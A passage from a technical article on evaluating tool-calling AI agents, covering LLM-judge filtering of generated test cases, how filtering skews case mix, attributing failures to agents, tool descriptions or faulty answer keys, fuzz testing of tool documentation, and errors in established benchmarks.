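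If the filter kept exactly half of the candidates, then out of every 1,000 it kept 390 good tasks and 110 bad ones, and rejected 190 good ones. Some of those 190 may have failed for a reason that people didn't count, such as a wrong difficulty label, so the judge may not have been wrong about all of them. The share of bad tasks among those kept is also uncertain, because 11 out of 50 is consistent with anything from about 13% to 35%. But a tester who used these tasks without further checks should expect many unfair failures. Rejecting good tasks was expensive too, because the dataset cost about $47,000 to produce, or $9 for each of its 5,144 tasks.

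Even the highest possible cut-off may let faulty cases through. *DKL* (2026), a method for teaching language models new knowledge, kept only question-and-answer pairs that a judge rated 10 out of 10. This reduced one set from 425 pairs to 313 and another from 2,269 to 1,554, yet it removed only about 71% of the pairs that people had identified as ill-formed. No cut-off can remove a faulty case that the judge gives the top score, so catching it takes a different check, such as a round trip.

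To choose a cut-off for a real test, the tester can have people label a sample at each score level, as when estimating the judge's error rates, and scale up the results to get a table like the one above. The tester should then confirm the chosen cut-off on fresh labels, because the setting that looks best on a small sample may do so partly by chance.

### How filtering changes the mix of cases

A filter can also change what the test measures. Calls with many parameters are harder to put into words, so their requests are more likely to contain a mistake. Suppose the writing model conveys each value correctly 98% of the time, independently of the others. A request with 4 values would be fully correct 92% of the time, one with 16 values 72% of the time, and one with 41 values, enough for IBM's largest tool, only 44% of the time. Even a judge that never made a mistake would therefore discard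 a much larger share of the long calls than of the short ones.

Bandlamudi and colleagues don't report which tools the 118 discarded cases called or how many parameters those calls had. If most had many parameters, discarding them probably made the test easier.

Uneven losses also occur outside tool use. *RFEval* (2026), a benchmark of whether models' stated reasoning is faithful, used an LLM to screen its examples. The screening removed 482 of 1,343 code-generation examples (36%) but only 93 of 1,200 logical-reasoning examples (8%). The code examples may well have had more faults, so this doesn't show that the LLM was wrong, but the screening reduced code from 16% of the collection to 12%.

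Rules about tools can have a larger effect. Liang and colleagues combined seven existing benchmarks after excluding duplicate tools, tools with incomplete specifications and tools that depend on time. They excluded time-dependent tools because benchmarks interpret relative dates differently. This precaution is reasonable, but it might also exclude create_ticket because of its due date.

Removing the conversations that used excluded tools left 4,340 of 6,531 conversations in the HammerBench benchmark, but only 51 of 1,000 in ComplexFuncBench. HammerBench's share of the combined test rose from 52% to 70%. An overall score on that test is very weak evidence of how well a model handles the kind of task in ComplexFuncBench.

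Round-trip checks also favor cases that the checking model can already solve. Suppose a user asks for a ticket "one step below urgent". The specification makes this priority 3, but a weak checking model might write 4. The filter then discards a difficult but fair case, and an agent with the same weakness is never tested on it. The problem is worst when the checking model is also the agent under test, because the filter would remove most of the cases that the agent gets wrong.

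Using several checking models reduces this effect. The tester can keep a case if any model recovers the reference call, and have a person read the cases that every model misses. Some of those will be bad, but the others may be the most useful tests in the collection.

### Finding and repairing the losses

A tester can check whether a filter has changed the mix of cases by comparing them before and after filtering. Castellani and colleagues did this for their collection of imitated tools and found that the number of arguments per tool and the argument types had about the same distribution after an audit removed the faulty tools.

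Comparing the kept cases with the full set shows whether a filter has removed most of the cases from any one field. The filter in *From Procedures to Permissions* kept 2,871 of 4,413 training examples. The paper reports that the kept examples cover several fields, including software engineering, data analytics and security, but a field could still have lost most of its examples.

For a collection of help-desk tools, the comparison might look like this:

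| Parameters in the reference call | Before filtering | After filtering | Share kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 400 | 372 | 93% |
| 4 to 9 | 400 | 328 | 82% |
| 10 or more | 200 | 120 | 60% |
| Total | 1,000 | 820 | 82% |

The overall figure of 82% doesn't show that the filter discarded 40% of the longest calls. The tester should make the same comparison for each tool, optional parameter and permitted value, since any of these can disappear without changing the totals much. Small differences could easily be due to chance, for example if one tool lost three of its ten cases and another lost one.

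One fix is to rewrite the rejected cases using the judge's explanation of what is wrong. Xia and colleagues' prompt supports this by requiring the judge to describe what an incomplete question is missing and how to improve it. The prompt also has a place for feedback from an earlier round.

UniToolCall gives the model up to three more attempts when an example fails. If none succeeds, the tool drops out of the synthetic data, so the tools that are hardest to write about are the most likely to disappear. Each attempt also produces a new example, including the call, so the model could succeed by choosing an easier call. Retries for a test case should keep the reference call and change only the request.

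Each retry also gives the judge another chance to accept a bad request. Suppose it wrongly accepts 30% of bad requests, and the writing model can't produce a good request for a particular call. After the original attempt and three retries, the chance that the judge has accepted at least one is 1 − 0.7<sup>4</sup>, or 76%, if its mistakes are independent. They probably aren't, because a judge that detects a missing value once will often detect it again. But rewritten cases are still riskier than those that passed the first time, so a person should read a larger sample of them.

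The tester can also set a quota for each tool, for example ten cases, and generate requests until every tool has reached it. If the filter keeps 60% of a tool's cases, filling a quota of ten takes about 17 candidates. Separate quotas for short and long calls are useful because otherwise all ten cases for a large tool may use only its mandatory parameters. When a tool can't fill its quota, someone should write the missing cases by hand, because lowering the cut-off would let in the faulty cases that the filter is supposed to remove.

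Quotas work best when generation is also varied. Xia and colleagues' sampling method penalises tasks that repeat the same combination of tools, which pushes the model towards rarer combinations before filtering.

A tester who has no time to generate more cases can calculate each group's pass rate and weight the groups by their original shares. In the example, the longest calls would count for 20% of the result instead of the 15% they make up after filtering. This corrects the proportions but doesn't restore any difficult requests that the filter removed within a group.

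### Filters that need no judge

Simple rules can remove some cases without a judge. *DeepTest Tool Competition 2026* (Sorokin, Vasilev and Pasini, 2026) describes a contest in which four programs generated questions for an assistant that answers from a car manual. The programs tried to find questions for which the assistant left out a safety warning. To imitate real drivers, the organisers accepted only questions that had fewer than 25 words and in which every word was in an English spelling dictionary.

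These rules are easy to apply, but they measure naturalness poorly. "What should I do for child restraint system if on icy roads?" satisfies both, although few drivers would phrase it that way. The rules would also work badly for the help desk. Request B has 26 words if the numbers in the date count, so the length rule would discard it and keep requests A and C, which have 14 and 19 words. The dictionary rule would probably reject all three because of the email address.

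A 24-word limit makes sense for questions to a car, but it is too short for a request that sets 41 parameters. For tool calls, the limit should grow with the number of values, and the dictionary check should ignore any word from the reference call.

The organisers also removed near-duplicates. They turned each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discarded any question whose similarity to an earlier one was above 0.95. Sorokin and colleagues say they chose this cut-off "based only on preliminary experiments".

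Two create_ticket requests that differ only in "high priority" and "low priority" would probably have almost the same embedding, but they check different values, so the program should compare the reference calls as well. Two similar requests are duplicates if they use the same tool, the same parameters and the same priority, since a different name or email address adds little. Xia and colleagues similarly compare the inputs of their software tests together with the expected outputs, and merge tests with a similarity above 0.9.

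It makes sense to remove duplicates after the judge has scored the cases, so that the program can keep the better of two similar requests. A rule that always keeps the earlier one might discard a good request and keep a faulty one. The similarity cut-off needs to be checked for each new collection, because different embedding models give different similarities for the same pair of texts. Reading a few dozen pairs just above and just below the cut-off will usually show whether it is too strict.

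## Running the tests and finding what caused a failure

An agent's tool call may differ from the reference call because the agent made a mistake, the tool's description lacked a rule the agent needed, or the test case is wrong.

### How IBM ran its tests

The 88 tools that Bandlamudi and colleagues tested came from three business applications:

| Application | Field | Tools | Most input parameters | Test cases |
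|---|---|---|---|---|
| FreshService | Help-desk tickets | 14 | 16 | 134 |
| Dun and Bradstreet | Business data | 23 | 13 | 273 |
| Salesloft | Sales | 51 | 41 | 340 |

The agent used ReAct, a common pattern in which a model reasons about the task, calls a tool, reads the result and repeats until it can answer. For each test, the researchers offered the agent the tool being tested among the ten most similar ones. They then compared the agent's call and the service's response with the reference call and its recorded response.

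The list of tools affects how hard a test is. If create_ticket is the only tool, the agent can't choose the wrong one. *MCPAgentBench* puts the correct tools in a list of 20 or 30, where the rest are distractors. Some distractors are unrelated to the task, and others are easy to confuse with the right tool. Unrelated tools mostly make the list longer, while similar ones force the agent to read the descriptions closely, so IBM's ten tools may be harder to choose from than 30 random ones. In the benchmark's experiments, three models scored only slightly lower overall with longer lists.

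A later IBM study, *Automated Creation and Enrichment Framework for Improved Invocation of Enterprise APIs*, by Agarwal, Gupta and colleagues, supports this. Agents chose the right tool about 10 percentage points less often for Kubernetes, a system for managing software on many computers, than for Salesloft. The researchers attribute this to Kubernetes having more tools (86 compared with 42), but many of the Kubernetes tools also had similar names and related functions.

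A company learns most by testing with the same list of tools its agent will have in use. Someone should also read the wrong-tool failures, because a list of similar tools is more likely to contain two that fit the request.

### What counts as an error

IBM sorts errors by what went wrong in the run:

- Wrong tool: the agent updates an old ticket when the user asked for a new one. A related error is calling the same tool over and over.
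- Missing or invented parameter: the agent leaves out the email address, or adds a field that create_ticket doesn't have.
- Wrong type: it sends text where the tool needs a number.
- Wrong value: it sends priority 2 for a high-priority problem.
- Output error: it can't interpret the tool's response, or the response is too long for the model.
- Execution error: the service rejects the password or is unavailable.

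One test case can have several kinds of error, so the error rates can add up to more than 100%. The clearest figure is the share of cases with no errors. This is stricter than the task completion rate, because an agent that sends a wrong value, reads the error message and corrects itself may still open the right ticket, but its run counts as having an error.

Most of IBM's errors were wrong types and wrong values. Values also cause errors on the Berkeley leaderboard. *Linguistic and Argument Diversity in Synthetic Data for Function-Calling Agents* (2026) examined three fine-tuned models on 200 tasks that need several calls. In 7% to 10% of the tasks, a model made the right number of calls but one didn't match the expected call, usually because of a parameter value.

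### Are natural requests harder?

Bandlamudi and colleagues took the cases with an accuracy score of 4 or 5 and grouped them by naturalness. The agent did worse on more natural requests:

| Naturalness score | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error-free cases | 92% | 80% | 68% | 65% |
| Wrong value | 8% | 18% | 29% | 31% |
| Wrong type | 8% | 19% | 32% | 32% |
| Missing parameter | 1% | 1% | 10% | 7% |
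| Wrong tool | 0% | 0% | 2% | 1% |

They conclude that natural requests are harder for agents. This is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of wording.

Chance is unlikely to explain the whole drop. The researchers don't report how many cases had each score, but scores 2, 3 and 5 must each have had at least 67, because some of their error rates are 1% and a single case out of 66 or fewer would round to at least 2%. Even with only 67 cases each, the 95% confidence intervals would be about 83% to 96% for a score of 2 and 53% to 75% for a score of 5. But the difference between 68% and 65% could easily be luck.

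Faulty test cases are a more serious problem. Granite wrote more natural requests than the other generator but was less accurate. If the analysis included requests from both generators, the groups with high naturalness scores probably contained more of Granite's requests and therefore more faulty cases, despite the accuracy filter. But faulty cases would explain the whole drop only if about 29% of the cases with a score of 5 were impossible to pass (0.92 × 0.71 is about 0.65). This assumes that every case with a score of 2 was possible to pass and that the agent did equally well on the remaining cases with a score of 5. That share would be high for a filtered set, so faulty cases probably account for only part of the difference.

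The groups also contained different calls. A request for a call with two parameters is easier to word naturally than one with 41, and it is probably easier for the agent too. That would make natural requests look easier than they are. Other differences could have the opposite effect, for example if the natural requests involved more parameters that need numbers.

The error types don't show whether natural wording caused the errors. At a score of 5, 31% of cases had a wrong value and 32% had a wrong type, but only 35% had any error, so at least 28% had both. This would happen if the agent read "high priority" and sent the word "high" instead of the number 3, which would be a real effect of natural wording. It would also happen if the agent sent "100" instead of 100 and the program counted that as both a wrong type and a wrong value, but that mistake has little to do with the wording of the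 request. Someone would have to read the failed calls to find out which was more common.

### Testing several wordings of the same call

A better experiment would use several wordings for each reference call. For the VPN ticket, the tester could use request A, request B and the hurried manager's message, which all convey the same four values. The agent would receive the same tools and date each time, so any consistent difference in the results would come from the wording.

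Suppose a tester writes a list-like and a natural request for each of 200 calls:

| | Natural request passes | Natural request fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| List-like request passes | 120 | 30 | 150 |
| List-like request fails | 10 | 40 | 50 |
| Total | 130 | 70 | 200 |

The pass rate is 75% for the list-like requests and 65% for the natural ones. Only the 40 calls whose results differ between the two wordings can show an effect of wording. If wording made no difference, these should split about evenly, and a split at least as uneven as 30 to 10 would occur about 0.2% of the time. Models can also give different answers to the same request, so the tester should run each request several times.

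The wordings must not differ in anything else. *Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) measured how often models called a tool under different wordings of a task. For Qwen2.5-72B on one set of tasks, the highest and lowest rates differed by 99 percentage points. Some of the difference came from a clause about the output format. When the researchers replaced it so that every wording ended in the same sentence, the gap for this model fell to zero. For Phi-4, it fell only from 34 points to 31.

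As with other generated requests, the agent being tested shouldn't write the wordings itself. *Intelligent Multimodal Retrieval and Reasoning for Geospatial Knowledge Discovery* (2026) compared systems that answer questions about geographic data. Rewording the questions changed the ranking, and GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 came out ahead of the researchers' own search system. Claude had drafted the reworded questions, so the researchers treat its result with caution.

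Matched experiments on related tasks have found that wording matters, though often less than IBM's table suggests. In *How Far Can Lightweight LLMs Go in Intent-to-SLO Translation?* (2026), small models turned 716 short operator requests, and three rewordings of each, into machine-readable performance targets. Accuracy (F1) was lower on the rewordings for 14 of 16 combinations of model and prompt, by up to 9.4 points. With worked examples in the prompt, three of the four models lost at most 2.5 points.

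The same study also included invalid requests, which a model should reject. Rewording lowered the rejection rate in 15 of the 16 combinations, by up to 18.8 points, apparently because ordinary phrasing made the invalid requests look normal. A matched experiment for create_ticket should therefore include requests with a missing email address, each worded both as a list and as a natural message.

*GLARE* (2026), a system that turns questions about a model's behaviour into database queries, produced the same query for reworded questions in 744 of 791 tests (94.1%). But consistency doesn't guarantee correctness. A simpler program based on fixed text patterns was consistent 95.0% of the time, yet it chose the wrong query template when a user wrote a synonym its patterns didn't cover.

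### Why the two models scored lower

Bandlamudi and colleagues also compared two agent models on the 629 cases that passed their accuracy filter:

| | Mistral-Large | Llama-3.1-405B |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free cases | 53% | 35% |
| Wrong value | 18% | 44% |
| Wrong type | 20% | 45% |
| Missing parameter | 9% | 19% |

Both results are below every level in the naturalness table, where the lowest was 65%. That table leaves out requests with a naturalness score of 1, but their results would have to be very low to bring the average down to 53%, and the trend in the table suggests they would be higher. The two tables therefore probably describe different conditions, such as different tool descriptions, agent settings or sets of cases. The researchers don't explain the gap, so figures from the two tables shouldn't be combined.

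Llama had also judged these requests accurate, but it made at least one error in 65% of the calls it produced from them. Checking whether a request contains known values is easier than working out those values from the request, which is one reason a judge's approval doesn't guarantee a high pass rate.

Agarwal and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-405B often sends every argument as a string, even when the tool needs a number, which may explain much of the difference between the models. On Salesloft, 21.7% of its arguments had the wrong type, compared with 0.15% for the much smaller Granite-8B. Forcing the output to fit the schema would prevent most such errors. Both agent models used by Bandlamudi and colleagues date from 2024, so their scores don't indicate how well current models would do.

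### Adding an example to the tool description

The same agent can do much better if the tool's description improves. Bandlamudi and colleagues ran Mistral-Large on the 134 FreshService cases twice, the second time with an example input in each tool's description:

| | Without example | With example |
|---|---|---|
| Error-free cases | 11% | 76% |
| Wrong type | 50% | 10% |
| Wrong value | 33% | 7% |
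| Missing parameter | 21% | 1% |
| Invented parameter | 21% | 1% |
| Wrong tool | 7% | 3% |

This suggests that the descriptions caused most of the failures that occurred without examples. However, the same method produced both the examples and the test calls, so the examples could show the agent the answer key's conventions, which may differ from what the service needs.

The paper's illustration shows how this could happen. Without an example, the agent sent a ticket's status and priority as the numbers 302 and 16, which the researchers count as a type error. When given an example, it sent them as the text "302" and "16", which they count as correct. If the service needed numbers, the example would have made the agent worse while raising its score. The call made with the example also has the email address hy@wdy.net, whereas the request has hy@wd.net. This may be a typo in the paper, but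 in a real run it would be a wrong value.

Agarwal and colleagues' test is more independent because people corrected the generated requests by hand. The researchers added examples and better descriptions of tools and parameters. On Salesloft, Llama-3.3-70B then left out 0.1% of arguments, down from 6.6%, and used the wrong type for 16.9%, down from 23.4%. But for Llama-3.1-405B, wrong types rose from 21.7% to 25.2%. Granite-8B chose the right Kubernetes tool less often, possibly because the descriptions were longer.

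Other developers also report gains. According to Anthropic's *advanced tool use*, accuracy on complex parameters rose from 72% to 90% in the company's internal tests of example inputs. Anthropic's *define tools* documents an optional field for them, and each example must fit the tool's schema. For create_ticket, it could contain:

```json
"input_examples": [
  {
    "subject": "Monitor flickers",
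    "email": "tom@example.org",
    "priority": 2,
    "due_by": "2026-12-18"
  }
]
```

This example shows the agent the date format and that the priority is a number. To find out whether such an example helps, the tester should take it from the service's documentation or write it by hand, check that the service accepts it, and use different values in the tests.

### Strict and lenient comparisons

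A strict comparison fails an agent for any difference from the reference call. In one of IBM's failures, the reference call had 100 results per page, sorted by "Priority" in the direction "DESC". The agent sent "100" as text, "priority" and "DESC order". A strict comparison counts all three as errors, but they may not be equally serious. "DESC order" is wrong if the service only accepts ASC and DESC, while the lower-case "priority" matters only if the service is case-sensitive.

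The comparison rules should therefore depend on the parameter. For create_ticket, the program could ignore capitalization in the email address but reject a different spelling. If the tool requires an integer, "3" is still a type error, even if the help desk's software converts it. The tester can also report two pass rates, one strict and one that ignores harmless differences. A large gap between them means much of the score depends on formatting.

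Testers can easily make the rules too lenient. *MCPAgentBench* compares both tool names and parameters by default, but only the names when a tool's parameters have no unique correct values. If a tester did this for create_ticket because many subject lines are acceptable, an agent could send the wrong priority and still pass. Relaxing the rule only for the subject line would be better.

The order of calls raises the same issue. One of the benchmark's two main scores ignores order, while the other requires the agent to make independent calls at the same time. On everyday tasks with two such calls, GPT-5 scored 73.75% on the first and 0% on the second because it made the calls one after the other. The stricter score is useful for measuring speed, but most users would get the same result either way.

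Another option is to compare the results of the calls. *Agent-Diff* (2026) checks how the agent's actions changed the data in business applications. *ToolSmith* (Vakudavathu, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar check when generating new tools. After a call that should change something, a program queries the service to confirm the change. For the help desk, the program would look up the new ticket and check its four fields. It should also check that the agent didn't open a second ticket. This method doesn't work for tools that only look things up, because they don't change anything.

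### Agent, description or test case?

The error type alone doesn't identify the cause. Suppose the reference call has the name "john doe" and the agent sends "John Doe", or the reference call has 100 and the agent sends "100". In either case, any of the three could be at fault:

| Cause | "john doe" and "John Doe" | 100 and "100" |
|---|---|---|
| Agent | The description says to copy the name exactly, and the agent changed it | The schema requires a number, and the agent sent text |
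| Tool description | The service distinguishes capitals, but the description doesn't mention this | The service needs a number, but the schema gives no type or the wrong one |
| Test case | The service ignores capitals, but the comparison doesn't | The tool takes text, and the reference call wrongly has a number |

The test case would also be at fault if the generated request contained "John Doe", because an agent that copied the name exactly would fail.

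IBM's framework recommends a fix for each error type. For a wrong value, the fix is to add examples to the tool definition, and for a missing parameter, it is to improve the parameter's description. None of the recommendations is to correct the request or the reference call, so a developer who followed them could rewrite a good description to fit a faulty test.

It makes sense to check the test case first. Someone fills in the arguments using the request, the tool specification and the agent's context, without looking at the reference call. If that person can't determine a value, the agent couldn't be expected to either. *Tool Calling for Arabic LLMs* (2025) found this fault in requests taken from longer conversations, where the missing information was in an earlier message. Many of the other argument errors in that study came from formatting rules.

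Next, the tester runs the reference call again. If the service now rejects it, the service or the answer key has probably changed since the test was written. If the call succeeds but returns no results, the generated values may not exist in the live service. Vakudavathu and colleagues avoid this by writing each test request with placeholders, then filling them with data from the service.

If the test case is sound, the tester can look for a gap in the description. One failure in *Agent-Diff* is much like the priority problem in create_ticket. The task required a high-priority issue in Linear, a project-management application where 2 means high priority. The agent, running on gpt-oss-120b, sent "HIGH" and got an error message that the field needed an integer. It tried to look up the schema, found nothing useful and guessed 3. Guessing was the agent's mistake, but a description of the scale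 would probably have prevented it.

To test that explanation, the tester would add the scale to the description, leave everything else unchanged and run the case several times. If the agent now passes consistently, the description was at least part of the cause. If it still sends 3, the agent is more likely the cause. Changing the request as well would make it unclear which change affected the result.

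Two benchmarks apply this principle on a larger scale. *ToolRobustBench* (2026) rewrites tool descriptions to remove phrases that match the request. Separately, it adds irrelevant context or a second goal to the request. *AgentNoiseBench* (2026) separates problems in users' messages, such as ambiguity, from problems in the tools, such as false outputs, and gives every agent the same altered tasks.

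### Searching for faulty documentation

Testers can also look for faulty tool descriptions directly. *ToolFuzz* (Milev, Balunović and colleagues, 2025) adapts fuzz testing, in which a program tries many unusual inputs to find ones that make software fail. ToolFuzz searches for requests that cause an agent to misuse a tool, and it needs no reference calls.

One part of ToolFuzz looks for crashes. It analyses the tool's code, generates inputs and keeps those that cause an error. A language model checks that each input seems to fit the documentation, then writes a request that contains it. ToolFuzz records the request if the agent's call to the tool also causes an error. This could reveal, for example, that a map tool rejects searches of 100 characters or more without mentioning the limit in its description.

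The other part of ToolFuzz looks for wrong answers. A model writes a template such as "Find [venue] in [city]" and fills it with different words for the same things. The agent should then make the same call and get the same result each time. In one example, a map tool found ten supermarkets near San Jose but no grocery stores. ToolFuzz reports a set of requests only if the calls differ, the outputs differ and an LLM judge finds that the agent's answers don't match an expected answer. To get the expected answer, it has a model answer the requests without the tool and takes the most common response.

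Milev and colleagues compared ToolFuzz with two simpler methods, in which GPT-4o wrote test requests from the tool's description, either with or without its source code. People then checked the answers that each method had flagged as wrong:

| Method | Requests tried | Flagged | Really wrong | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToolFuzz | 2,521 | 1,156 | 622 | 534 |
| GPT-4o with description | 7,308 | 124 | 11 | 113 |
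| GPT-4o with description and code | 9,701 | 178 | 15 | 163 |

ToolFuzz found far more wrong answers with fewer requests. Someone has to read every flagged request, because 46% of them were false alarms, although the abstract describes the false positive rate as low. The human check confirmed only that the answers were wrong, not that the documentation was to blame, and several of the 622 requests may have exposed the same gap in the documentation.

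For crashes, ToolFuzz's main advantage was that it needed fewer requests. It found 41 distinct errors with 3,297 requests, while one simpler method found 38 with 28,824 and the other found 42 with 20,440.

In one case, a user asked for cancer papers from 2020, and the agent searched PubMed, a database of medical papers, with "2020" added to the search terms. The tool returned a paper from 2024 because date searches need a special syntax that the tool's description didn't mention. After the researchers added the syntax to the description, the agent found a paper from 2020.

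To see whether such findings help more generally, Milev and colleagues gave the failed requests to a language model and had it rewrite the descriptions. They then measured how many tasks an agent running on GPT-4o-mini completed. For comparison, GPT-4o rewrote the descriptions without seeing the failures:

| Tools | Original description | Best rewrite without the failures | Rewrite with the failures |
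|---|---|---|---|
| Command-line terminal | 21.5% | 25.4% | 30.4% |
| File management | 22.2% | 31.9% | 33.4% |
| GitHub | 62.6% | 64.5% | 68.8% |

For the file-management tools, most of the gain came from rewriting the descriptions alone, and showing the model the failures added only 1.5 points. Showing the failures added more for the other two, apparently because a model couldn't repair their descriptions as well without seeing what had gone wrong. These agents are from the GPT-4o era, and a current model might work around some of the gaps in the descriptions.

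A tester could run ToolFuzz on create_ticket before generating the main test, so that fewer failures come from the tool's description. The requests ToolFuzz finds should not count toward the pass rate, because it selected them for causing failures. They are still useful for checking that a later change to the description hasn't brought back an old fault.

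## How well filtered tests predict reliability with real users

Filtering leaves some faulty cases in a test, and they matter most when the agent is good. In the earlier example of choosing a threshold, the filter kept 760 good cases and 60 bad ones, so 7.3% of the test was bad. Suppose two agents take this test. One handles 98% of the good cases correctly and the other 99.5%, and both fail every bad case:

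| | Agent that is right 98% of the time | Agent that is right 99.5% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Failures on the 760 good cases | 15 | 4 |
| Failures on the 60 bad cases | 60 | 60 |
| Pass rate | 90.8% | 92.2% |
| Share of failures that are the test's fault | 80% | 94% |

The first agent makes four times as many mistakes as the second, but their pass rates differ by only 1.4 points. A company that read the 90.8% pass rate as a measure of reliability would expect about one request in eleven to go wrong, when the true figure is one in fifty.

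Bad cases distort the results less for a weak agent. An agent that got 60% of the good cases right would score 55.6% overall, and bad cases would cause only about a sixth of its failures. This probably applies to IBM's two agents, with 35% and 53% of cases free of errors.

A tester who knows the share of bad cases can correct for it by dividing the pass rate by the share of good ones (0.908 / 0.927 = 0.98). But the share of bad cases is usually a rough estimate. If it is somewhere between 5% and 9%, the corrected rate is between 95.6% and 99.8%, too wide a range to tell the two agents apart. Reading the first agent's 75 failures and removing those the agent didn't cause is more useful. The tester should also check some of the passes, because a faulty case can hide an agent's mistake.

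### Errors in established benchmarks

How much this matters in late 2026 depends on how often current agents get a single call right, which the best-known leaderboard no longer shows clearly. LLM Reference's *BFCL*, a page that tracks the Berkeley leaderboard, lists a top overall score of 77.5 for version 4. Ordinary function calls make up only 20% of that score, with the rest coming from conversations with several turns (30%), tasks such as web search (40%), and cases where the model should call nothing (10%). A model could therefore get nearly all single calls right and still score 77.5. The leaderboard also hasn't changed since April, according to LLM Reference's *Best LLMs for JSON / Tool use (2026)*, which has no BFCL score for newer models such as Claude Fable 5.2.

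The evidence about errors in the tests is better. In *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, Vaghasiya, Bhat and colleagues (2026) had three experts read the complete records of 496 test runs from four tool-calling benchmarks. The experts disagreed with the official verdict on 92 runs (18.5%). For version 4 of the Berkeley leaderboard, they disagreed on 40 of 200 runs.

In one group of 50 tasks from the Berkeley leaderboard, the agent failed 25, 20 of them because the final state of the simulated software didn't match the expected state. Sometimes the agent had left out a required action. In other cases, the only difference was punctuation or a field unrelated to the request. These tasks involve several turns, so the leaderboard's answer keys for single calls may well be more accurate.

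The experts also found wrong reference answers in τ²-Bench, which tests customer-service agents. In one task, a user cancels two flight reservations and asks what the other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly answered $708 but failed because the test searched its reply for "1628", a total that included the cancelled flights. In another task, a user wanted to return two orders. The agent transferred the conversation to a human without returning anything, yet it passed because the test required an unchanged database. Of the 11 disagreements in this benchmark, eight were unfair failures and three were undeserved passes.

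Vaghasiya and colleagues ran only one model on each benchmark, and they have their own benchmark, Tool-Veritas, to promote, but its results are still informative. Across six models and 70 tasks, its verdicts matched the experts' in 401 of 420 cases (95.5%). In the other 19, it failed a model that the experts passed. These errors affected some models more than others. Tool-Veritas passed Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 66 tasks and GPT-4o-mini on 58, while the experts passed them on 66 and 64, so errors in the test accounted for six of the eight tasks separating the two models.

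Correcting a benchmark can change models' rankings as well as their scores. In *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (2026), a program searched for faulty tasks, partly by using records of agents' attempts. Removing the tasks it flagged that way raised scores by 10.5% on average and changed leaderboard rankings. Scores would also rise if the program just flagged whatever tasks agents had failed, and the paper includes a statistical test for this.

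*Switchcraft* (2026) describes a low-effort way to find wrong reference calls. The researchers noticed that some reference calls in ConFETTI, a set of 506 function-calling examples, didn't match the conversation. They gave GPT-5 each conversation, the available functions and the reference call, and asked whether the call was correct. A person then accepted or declined each correction GPT-5 suggested, or edited the example by hand. The same check would work for generated tests. As with round-trip checks, the reviewing model should not be one of the agents under test.

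### How generated requests differ from real ones

Even a test with no bad cases can mislead if its requests differ from those that users send. *SynAE* measures this difference. It rates a synthetic test set for validity (whether the calls and outputs do what the instructions ask), diversity (how varied the set is) and fidelity (how closely it resembles real data). Fidelity matters most for predicting results with real users, and it is the only one of the three that requires real data. *SynAE* measures it in several ways:

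- Similarity of requests: a program turns each request into an embedding. Precision is the share of synthetic requests that are close to a real one, and recall is the share of real requests that are close to a synthetic one. A set with high precision and low recall contains believable requests but misses some of the things users ask for.
- Choice of tools: the program compares how often each tool occurs in the two sets.
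- Sequence of calls: it compares how many calls each task needs and which tools follow one another.
- Results: it runs several agents on both sets and compares their success rates and their ranking.

For the choice of tools, *SynAE* uses the total variation distance. With p<sub>i</sub> as a tool's share of the real calls and q<sub>i</sub> as its share of the synthetic ones, the distance is:

½ Σ |p<sub>i</sub> − q<sub>i</sub>|

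It is 0 if the shares are identical and 1 if the two sets have no tools in common. Suppose the help desk also has tools for checking and assigning tickets, and the tester has generated the same number of cases for each tool:

| Tool | Share of real requests | Share of test cases | Agent's pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| create_ticket | 60% | 33.3% | 99% |
| check_ticket | 30% | 33.3% | 95% |
| assign_ticket | 10% | 33.3% | 80% |

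The distance is 0.27. The agent's pass rate on the test is 91.3%, but it rises to 95.9% when each tool is weighted by its share of real use, so the test understates the agent's reliability. If employees mostly assigned tickets, the test would overstate it instead.

*SynAE* had no logs from real users, so it used three existing benchmarks, with 200 to 260 examples each, as the real data. It then altered the examples in known ways to check whether its measures changed. One experiment blanked out words and had a model fill the gaps. As more words were replaced, the requests became more varied but less like the originals, so choosing a test set by diversity alone would have favored the one with the most replaced words. Another experiment repeated one conversation many times, which reduced both diversity and fidelity.

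A stable ranking of agents was weak evidence of a test set's quality. When the researchers filled a whole test set with copies of one conversation about tourist attractions, three agents' success rates changed by 18 points on average, but their order stayed the same. Three agents can easily keep their order by luck. One of them, Llama-3.1-8B, had also written the reference calls for the altered sets, which may have helped it.

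*Beyond Benchmark Scores* (Kucia and Gawlik, 2026) compares generated questions with genuine ones for a chatbot that searches a university faculty's documents. Searching documents is a different task from calling tools, but the chatbot's developers also had to invent questions before launch. Google's Gemini Notebook wrote 1,851 questions based on the documents, and 89 surveyed students supplied 322 questions that they had recently needed answered.

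| | Generated questions | Students' questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | 15.7 words | 6.8 words |
| Share about class schedules | 8.3% | 27.0% |
| Different sources needed | 165 | 53 |
| Share that need one of the top three sources | 15.1% | 44.4% |
| Share that no single source could answer | 0% | 49% |
| Right source among the first five results | 90% | 53% |

The last row shows the result for the search system that did best on the generated questions. Like the two rows about which sources the questions needed, it covers only the 165 student questions that a single source could answer. On these, a program that always returned the five most popular sources would have done slightly better, at 54.5%.

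The generated questions also made a slower system look worthwhile. A hybrid search, which matches keywords as well as meaning, found the right source for 90% of them, compared with 85% for a search by meaning alone. For the students' 165 questions, the hybrid found the right source for 87 and the simpler search for 90, and the hybrid took 2.7 seconds per question instead of 1.6. The hybrid's advantage seems to have disappeared. Kucia and Gawlik describe the ranking as inverted, but a difference of three questions could easily be luck.

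Students may write less in a survey than they would to a chatbot, which could exaggerate the difference in length. This brevity is less likely to explain why so many of them asked about the same few things. Generating more questions wouldn't have helped, because a random 165 of the generated questions already covered 93% of the topics in the full set, and further questions mostly added more sources.

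### Simulated users are too helpful

Conversations show the same pattern. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people and 31 language models play the customer in the same 165 airline and retail tasks. The agent, always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of the conversations with people and 77.8% of those with the easiest simulated customer, so it failed about 1.6 times as often with people.

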